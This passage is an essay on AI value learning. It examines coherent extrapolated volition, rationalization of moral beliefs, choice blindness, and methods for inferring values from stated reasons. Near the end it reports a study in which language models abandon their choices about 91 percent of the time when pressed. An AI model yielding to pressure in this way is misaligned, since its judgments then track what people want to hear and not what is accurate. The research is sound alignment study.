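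In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) asks how anyone could compare a religious life with a secular one, when each would make her a different person with different desires. Rosati also denies that a fully informed self has authority over the actual one. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, she argues that full information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although the person may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals can count among her motives. Yudkowsky's condition about the people we wish we were seems to serve the same purpose.

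Some objections that would refute a definition of what is good for someone need not refute Yudkowsky's proposal because, as crazy88 points out, the AI needs only a reasonably accurate guide to what people value. Most of the objections also concern comparisons between whole lives, while whether executions deter murder is a much narrower question. But even one fact can lead to conflicting advice if a person's response depends on how she learns it.

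### Three meanings of "knew more"

How Fred learns where the diamond is makes no difference in the boxes example, but how people learn facts about executions may matter, because they can resist a fact or explain it away. The table separates three things an AI might do. This division is an inference from the experiments on reverse influence and does not come from Yudkowsky or the philosophers above.

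| Meaning | What the AI does | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replaces a person's false beliefs and keeps the values it has inferred for her | It can separate values from beliefs and has inferred the values correctly |
| Simulation | Predicts how she would really respond to learning the facts | Her real response shows what she wants, even if she rationalizes |
| Impartial simulation | Predicts how she would respond if her moral view could not influence her factual beliefs | It can identify this influence and is right to remove it |

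A comment on crazy88's essay illustrates substitution with a man who is about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. An AI separates his values from his beliefs, replaces his beliefs with its own, and works out what he would then choose. He has no opportunity to argue with the evidence, so rationalization cannot affect the result.

But the AI has to know which parts of his mind are values. Loynd (2007) objects that most human goals contain beliefs, and that removing those beliefs layer by layer would leave only biological drives. Even Fred's diamond raises this difficulty. A participant in the online discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* suggests that people may want a diamond only for the wealth it represents or for what they could buy with it, and argues that people don't know which of their values are ends in themselves. Loynd's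 conclusion seems too strong. A person's dislike of pain, for example, does not depend on any disputed fact, though approval of the death penalty is a harder case.

Simulation doesn't require the AI to separate values from beliefs, because it predicts how the whole person would respond. Brandt's test is similar, since it also depends on how exposure to the facts would affect someone's desires. But if real people keep their moral views after a correction, accurate simulations of them will too. Lilley and Wheaton's participants overestimated how much the facts would change their views, so an AI that relied on people's own predictions could reach a different answer from one that simulated them.

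Yudkowsky discusses a stubborn Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this volition "muddled", meaning that it contradicts itself. Fred's indignation at least shows that he wanted the diamond and not the box. A stubborn supporter of executions may never reveal her priorities this way, because no evidence that executions do not deter will be as clear as an empty box.

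The result of a simulation may also depend on how the AI presents the facts. In Velez and Liu's experiments, hostile arguments strengthened people's attitudes and calmer ones did not. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, describes a similar problem with people whose preferences are circular. They might ask for very different things depending on how the circularity was explained to them.

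Impartial simulation is closest to another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that this reason is a rationalization, that he simply hates Steve, and that he believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. If his hatred were weaker, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Proving that Steve is harmless might not have changed Fred's mind, because he could have found another reason.

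### Two supporters of the death penalty

Suppose two Nebraskans, Dana and Ed, both support the death penalty and both say that they do so because it deters murder. In this invented example, each of them approves of it if the following score is at least 1:

score = retribution weight + deterrence weight × belief in deterrence

The weights represent how much each consideration matters to them, and belief, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.9 for both. Dana's weights are 0.3 for retribution and 1.0 for deterrence, so her score is 0.3 + 1.0 × 0.9 = 1.20. Ed's weights are 1.1 and 0.1, so his score is 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.19. Both would give a pollster the same opinion and the same reason.

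The AI knows that a belief of 0.2 would be accurate. Using that value lowers Dana's score to 0.50 but Ed's only to 1.12, so Dana would oppose executions if she knew more, and Ed would still support them. Her belief about deterrence supports her moral judgment, while his is a rationalization. If the AI had taken Ed at his word and given him Dana's weights, it would have wrongly concluded that he would oppose executions too.

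Simulation gives a different result. Suppose Dana and Ed both want to keep their moral view and so dismiss most of the evidence. Their belief in deterrence falls only to 0.8, so Dana scores 1.10 and Ed scores 1.18, and both still approve.

In an impartial simulation, both fully accept the evidence. Dana's score is again 0.50. Ed's depends on where his retribution weight came from. On a coherence model, believing for years that executions save lives could have strengthened his feeling that murderers deserve to die. If losing that belief lowered his retribution weight from 1.1 to 0.9, his score would be 0.92, and he too would oppose executions. Substitution doesn't capture this change because it keeps his values fixed.

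| | Today | Substitution | Simulation | Impartial simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1.20, approves | 0.50, opposes | 1.10, approves | 0.50, opposes |
| Ed | 1.19, approves | 1.12, approves | 1.18, approves | 0.92, opposes |

Dana and Ed therefore disagree under substitution, both approve under simulation, and both disapprove under impartial simulation, even though the facts about deterrence are the same in all three.

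### Do the other conditions help?

Yudkowsky intended knowledge to be only one of several conditions, and the others might reduce rationalization. If Ed thought faster, he might notice that deterrence makes almost no difference to his view. He might also run out of credible excuses. But thinking faster could just help Dana find more sophisticated objections to the studies.

Growing up together would expose Dana's objections to other people's criticism. But she might also spend her simulated life among people who agree with her. Yudkowsky allows the extrapolation to leave out some social influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. Someone then has to decide which friends and news sources to leave out as well.

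The condition about being the people we wish we were is more promising, because it uses the person's own standards. If Dana wants to judge evidence fairly, an AI that removes the influence of her moral view is doing what she wants. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* has a similar example, in which someone campaigns against green shoes and believes his motives are good. He would change his mind if he saw how bitter he is towards people who wear them.

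But Cusimano and Lombrozo's studies suggest that not everyone would want to be impartial. A woman who believes in a friend's innocence out of loyalty may not want an AI to remove that influence.

Yudkowsky also says that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. For example, it would include one of Fred's desires only if Fred wants that desire to count. But Dana thinks her belief in deterrence comes from evidence, so today she would see nothing to remove. The AI would first have to tell her how she came to hold the belief, and she might rationalize her response to that news too.

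### Would the AI notice the problem?

Yudkowsky's AI would have much more evidence than what people say. He imagines it might have a complete readout of Fred's brain, and in the example of Steve it also examines the history of Fred's thoughts. An AI with such a good model could distinguish Dana from Ed, because their different weights would make them respond differently if they came to believe that executions do not deter. The two-weight example therefore shows that relying on stated reasons is dangerous, not that the AI's task is impossible.

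However, even a perfect model of Dana would only let the AI predict the result of each procedure. The AI would know that she would approve of executions after an ordinary lesson on deterrence and disapprove after an impartial one, but it would still have to choose between the two procedures.

Perhaps the AI should not choose. Yudkowsky wants it to measure how unpredictable and contradictory an extrapolation is. If the result is too chaotic, he wants it to leave the question open and call a programmer, or else shut down safely. Arbital adds that if people's extrapolated volitions disagree about something, the AI should leave it alone. If they disagree about everything, its builders have probably defined extrapolation badly.

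This is a good reply for the death penalty, which an AI could leave to voters. Disagreement among the three procedures would be a useful warning that the answer depends on how people learn. But agreement is less reassuring, because a shared bias also produces it. If nearly everyone wanted to believe that victims deserve their fate, simulated people might agree to neglect victims however much they learned.

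Builders could also create agreement by trying one definition after another, such as substitution, then simulation, then impartial simulation, and keeping whichever made people agree. The one they kept could still have hidden flaws. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the final one would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

Consulting many versions of each person doesn't avoid this problem. crazy88 discusses a parliament, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which versions of someone from different times and possible lives vote and trade with one another. This could settle conflicting advice, but crazy88 accepts that choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad" if most possible lives would drive the person insane. Similarly, a parliament of Danas who all dismissed the evidence would vote unanimously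 for executions.

Yudkowsky has become more cautious about carrying out the proposal. Arbital recommends it only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal, and says it should not be the goal of the first very advanced AI. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky writes that this was probably never a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt. Arbital also concedes that even terms like "know more" seem "complicated and value-laden".

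### Which influences are distortions?

An impartial simulation that removed every effect of moral judgment on factual belief would also remove reasonable inferences, such as expecting a cruel policy to fail because past cruel policies usually failed. The AI could check whether cruel policies fail more often than others, and keep the inference if they do.

Other cases are harder to check. Someone who is horrified by the idea of pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma may picture his pain more vividly, and Brandt and Railton want people to consider the facts vividly. Her horror may have made her better informed about what pushing him would involve, or it may have made her give his pain too much attention compared with the deaths of the people on the track. To decide which happened, we have to decide how much attention his pain deserves, which is a moral question.

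Arbital tries to answer such questions by people's own standards. It distinguishes valid arguments from those that "merely change our minds", such as spiralling patterns of pixels that might hack a human brain. The AI would count an argument as valid if people themselves would do so on reflection. Almost everyone would reject the pixels as a valid argument, and most people would probably agree with Fred that hatred is a bad reason to kill.

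But people also disagree about standards. Dana might hear all the evidence, learn how her moral view has affected her reading of it, and still support executions. Yudkowsky says that when people deal with one another, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody else should claim to know what he really wants. He thinks a very powerful AI may sometimes need to look beyond what someone says he wants, because carrying out a dangerous wish could be disastrous.

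Ed might go further than Dana and defend the influence of his anger on his beliefs. He could say that anger at murderers helps him see what justice requires, though Fred would not say this about his hatred of Steve. A complete model of Ed's brain would show exactly how his anger affects his beliefs, but the AI would still need a moral standard to decide whether to remove that influence.

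## Can an AI system learn people's values from the reasons they give?

Yudkowsky's imagined AI can examine Fred's brain, but existing AI systems have to infer what people value from their choices, ratings and statements. Researchers call this preference learning, and a system that does it is a value learner. Suppose a woman tells a value learner that she opposes a policy "because it does not work". Before acting on her behalf, the value learner has to determine whether that reason is a supporting belief or a rationalization.

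In the most common form of preference learning, a person sees two options, such as two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. The system gives each option a score, r, and adjusts the scores to fit people's choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

chance of choosing A over B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give each option a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point gives A a 73 percent chance. Developers then train an AI to produce options with high scores.

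The formula allows for random slips but not for mistaken beliefs. If Fred asks for box A because he mistakenly thinks the diamond is inside, a system that is given only his choice will infer that he likes box A.

### What current methods do with a reason

People's choices often fit several explanations. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone training a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A system could fit these choices perfectly by rewarding redness, and would then choose a small red box over a large blue one.

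They therefore ask for a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". Their method represents the robot's movements and the reason as lists of numbers, and splits each movement's score into a part that matches the reason and a remainder. Training makes the matching part explain the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the remainder to be the same for both options. In simulated robot tasks, the method's scores were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of other methods when misleading correlations changed.

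The method depends on people giving the real reason for their choice, which is a safe assumption for boxes. But if the woman's reason is a rationalization, the method will treat the policy's results as the cause of her opposition. Her real objection will end up in the remainder, which the stricter version trains the system to ignore.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) also collects reasons. People compare simulated sequences of behaviour and can give several safety justifications for their preference. The justifications become part of the label the system learns from, so a rationalization would alter the training data.

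Other methods interview people. Moral graph elicitation, proposed in 2024, uses a language model to ask people about their values. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people chatted casually with a chatbot for several weeks, then spent two hours examining the values an AI had extracted from those conversations.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested how well an interview predicts people's judgments. They showed 21 people examples of a software agent gathering apples on a shared farm, and asked whether it was behaving respectfully and why. A language model guessed which features each person was relying on and suggested others to consider. A language model then used the whole conversation to predict that person's judgments of new examples. It reached 68 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective conversation.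 In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car, and the figures were 65 and 53 percent. But in that study, a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's judgments, without their reasons, reached 79 percent.

Blair and colleagues explained in advance exactly how the farm worked, so that differences between people would reflect their opinions rather than their assumptions about the facts. Nobody can do this for the death penalty, where people also disagree about the facts.

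During the interviews, several participants revised their definition of respect after reading the language model's suggestions. Blair and colleagues think this helped people work out what they value, and it may well have. But participants judged the test examples after the conversation, so if a suggestion changed someone's mind, the system's prediction would look more accurate because the system had influenced the answer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) suggests that such influence may not wear off quickly.

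### Do people know their own reasons?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence that people can be wrong about the reasons for their choices. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

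Another of their experiments is closer to reverse influence. Students watched an interview with a teacher with a European accent, who acted either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked him more and found his accent, appearance and mannerisms more irritating. They said these features had made them dislike him. But the accent and appearance were essentially the same in both versions, so their dislike had affected how they judged the features.

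Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own reactions much as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly cause them. "It does not work" is a very plausible reason for opposing a policy, so on this account the woman might give it whether or not it had influenced her.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right that something else mattered more. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective and that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes Ericsson and Simon's 1984 defence of verbal reports as "a rich source of data".

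More recent evidence suggests that people know more about how they make choices than earlier studies indicated. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films. The options varied on nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic. The researchers used each person's choices to calculate how much weight they gave each attribute, then compared these weights with the ones the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A sample of 147 decision scientists and other experts had predicted 0.44 for homes. Observers who studied someone else's choices and were offered a bonus for accuracy described that person's weights less accurately than the person did.

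People can therefore know a lot about why they choose as they do. But the participants in Morris and colleagues' study had a list of the relevant attributes and knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They also had little reason to prefer one explanation of their choice to another. Someone who has opposed a policy for years may have forgotten how she came to oppose it, and "it does not work" sounds better in an argument than "I dislike the people who support it".

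### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick from stage magic to reverse some of people's answers to a survey of moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had come away, revealing reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that governments should be allowed to. The researchers asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were reversed.

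Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the reversed answers as their own. Fifty-three percent argued for the opposite of their original view at least once, as judged unanimously by three raters who did not know the participants' original answers. Participants noticed reversals more often when their original answers were stronger, but they still missed 31 percent of reversals when those answers were at the ends of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than others.

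Psychologists call this choice blindness. Some participants may have noticed the reversal but been too polite to object, especially because the researcher summed up the reversed answer aloud before asking them to explain it. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by promising not to judge anyone's opinions and asking several times afterwards whether anything had seemed odd.

An AI system that learned values from these explanations would have learned the opposite of what people first said. But people may still have had reasons for their original answers, since someone can have a good reason to oppose surveillance and also know the case for it. Hall and colleagues add that the results are a problem for Haidt's theory too, because if a gut feeling had produced the first answer, the reversed one should have felt wrong.

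*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated choice blindness in various domains. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found it in the task that supplies much of the training data for chatbots. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. Four times per person, the page asking for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They reported only 9 percent of these swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star and, after the swap, praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained errors.

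Wu concludes that the preferences in such data are unstable. However, nobody swaps people's answers in ordinary data labeling, so their choices may be sound even if they could be tricked into defending different ones. The participants also had no strong attachment to either answer and could not see both answers side by side when they explained their choice. The experiment casts more direct doubt on written reasons, which methods like Hwang and colleagues' treat as the more informative part of the data.

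### Same behaviour, opposite values

If people's explanations are unreliable, a value learner that ignores them and only watches what people do still cannot separate a person's values from her errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. The table shows three combinations that fit a woman who always votes against a policy.

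| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| The policy to fail | She does what achieves her aim |
| The policy to pass | She does the opposite of what achieves her aim |
| Nothing in particular | She votes against it whatever she wants |

Only the first is sensible, but all three predict her votes perfectly. More generally, for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI can already predict everything the person will do.

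When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because a realistic account of human biases is complicated and the absurd combinations are among the simplest. This part of their argument depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity. They conclude that developers have to add "normative assumptions" about which parts of behaviour are mistakes.

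Giving a reason is also behaviour, so the same problem applies to reasons. A value learner has to assume something about how people talk before it can take "because it does not work" as an honest and accurate report. The task is not hopeless, though. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. But people are less likely to agree about whether Ed's anger at murderers distorts his beliefs or informs them.

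### When beliefs depend on values

One approach is to build in assumptions about how people make mistakes, and then infer their values and beliefs together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her on the direct route, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The paper's system considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, and calculates how well each explains her route. People who saw the same routes offered similar explanations.

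Before the system sees any behaviour, it assumes that preferences and beliefs are independent, so knowing how much someone likes noodles doesn't help it predict whether she thinks the shop is open. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies joint inference to AI models playing games, likewise starts by assuming that a model's preferences are independent of the way it makes decisions. Treating preferences and beliefs as independent is reasonable in the noodle example, but Liu and Ditto's surveys suggest that the assumption is false for moral issues.

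In an invented example, half of a population objects to a policy in itself, half believes it does not work, and anyone who holds either view opposes it. In one version, the two views are independent. In the other, 80 percent of those who object to the policy in itself also believe it does not work, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. The table shows how likely a woman is to object to the policy in itself.

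| What the value learner knows | Views independent | Views linked |
|---|---|---|
| She opposes the policy | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| She also believes that it does not work | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If the views are independent, her belief that the policy doesn't work is another possible explanation for her opposition, so it becomes less likely that she objects to the policy in itself. If they are linked, the belief is also a sign that she objects to the policy in itself. A system that wrongly assumed independence would predict that half of the people like her would drop their opposition once they learned that the policy works, but only a fifth would.

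The assumption is easy to change, because joint inference also works with linked views. It is harder to find out how strong the link is for a particular issue and population. The cause of the link, such as reverse influence or party loyalty, doesn't matter for this calculation. But to predict what the woman would come to believe if her moral view changed, the system would also need to know which view influences the other.

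### What one failed correction shows

A value learner can also learn from what happens when someone corrects the woman's belief. Suppose that if the belief supports her view, she will switch sides on correction with a chance of 0.8. If it is a rationalization, the chance is 0.1. At first the value learner thinks the two possibilities equally likely, so it predicts that she will switch with a chance of

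0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

She reads good evidence that the policy works, and still opposes it. A person with a supporting belief would do this with a chance of 0.2, and a person with a rationalization with a chance of 0.9. The chance that her reason is a rationalization is now

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

The predicted chance that she will switch after a later correction, perhaps with stronger evidence, falls to

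0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.23.

After a second failure, the chance of rationalization would be 0.95 and the predicted chance of a switch would be 0.13. A system that accepted what she said would still predict a 0.8 chance of a switch.

However, she may have kept her position because she did not believe the correction. If only half of people accept it, whichever kind of reason they have, the chance of switching is 0.4 if the reason she gave was her real one and 0.05 if it was a rationalization. One failure to switch then raises the chance of rationalization only to 0.61. The value learner should therefore ask whether she now thinks the policy works. The calculation for a second failure also assumes that the two failures are independent evidence, which is false if she rejected both corrections because she distrusts their source.

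### Checking a stated reason

It would help to ask the woman, before she hears the evidence, "If this policy worked, would you support it?" Since people tend to overestimate how much facts will change their views, a "yes" is weak evidence against rationalization. If 90 percent of people with a supporting belief would say yes, and 60 percent of people with a rationalization would too, a "yes" lowers the chance of rationalization only from 0.5 to 0.4. A "no" is more informative because it raises the chance to 0.8.

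A value learner could also vary the facts and see how her choices change, as Morris and colleagues did with homes. It could describe many versions of the policy that differ in how well they work, what they cost and whom they harm, and ask which she would support. If her answers hardly depend on how well the policy works, her stated reason is probably not what matters to her. The same method would solve the robot's problem, since a choice between a large blue box and a small red one would show whether size or colour matters more.

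*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers. A language model rewrites an answer to remove one feature while changing as little unrelated content as possible. Descriptions of policies are harder to edit this way because changing one fact may change several of a reader's beliefs. Someone who reads that executions deter murder may also infer that the courts are competent. She may also refuse to accept the premise, as some people probably did with Liu and Ditto's "even if" questions.

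If the woman replaces her reason with a new one, that is further evidence of rationalization, provided that the value learner asked for all her reasons at the start. If people who are rationalizing produce a new reason three times as often as other people who fail to switch, a new reason would raise the chance of rationalization from 0.82 to 0.93. But Hall and colleagues' participants found reasons for whatever answer was in front of them, so the value learner should ask whether she has changed her mind rather than ask her to defend her view.

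Better introspection might reduce the need for these checks. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* discusses training people to notice their own mental processes, but warns that any improvement in their reports might come from better guesses about themselves rather than direct awareness. More accurate reports would help a value learner either way. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose and checking whether their choices are consistent, but tested neither idea.

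### Language models as stand-ins

Interviewing people and correcting their beliefs is slow, so developers sometimes use language models instead of people to judge answers. A model that does not share people's biases could mispredict how they would respond to a correction.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) found a bias in models that people may lack. The researchers added an emotion to descriptions of everyday dilemmas, such as "Feeling joy" before a sentence about buying a puppy from a breeder, and asked seven models how acceptable the action was. Positive emotions raised some models' ratings by up to 1.21 points on a 7-point scale, and negative ones lowered them by up to 1.15. Human raters did not show this systematic shift. The effect was generally weaker in larger models, so it may be weaker still in newer ones.

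Wu found a different weakness in fifteen models. When Wu calmly told them that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, nine nearly always objected, while the other six accepted the error in 4 to 33 percent of cases. But when Wu described a model's choice correctly and pressed it to change, the typical model changed its choice about 91 percent of the time. A developer who challenged such a model's reasons would mostly measure how readily it agrees.

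Neither experiment shows whether models' moral judgments shape their factual estimates, because Saim and Jiang measured moral verdicts and Wu measured choices between answers. A direct test would repeat Liu and Ditto's essay experiment by giving a model an argument that executions are wrong in themselves and then asking it how many murders executions prevent. If the argument changed the model's estimate as it changes people's, that would be a fault in a model used to advise people about deterrence, but an advantage in one used to predict what people will say.
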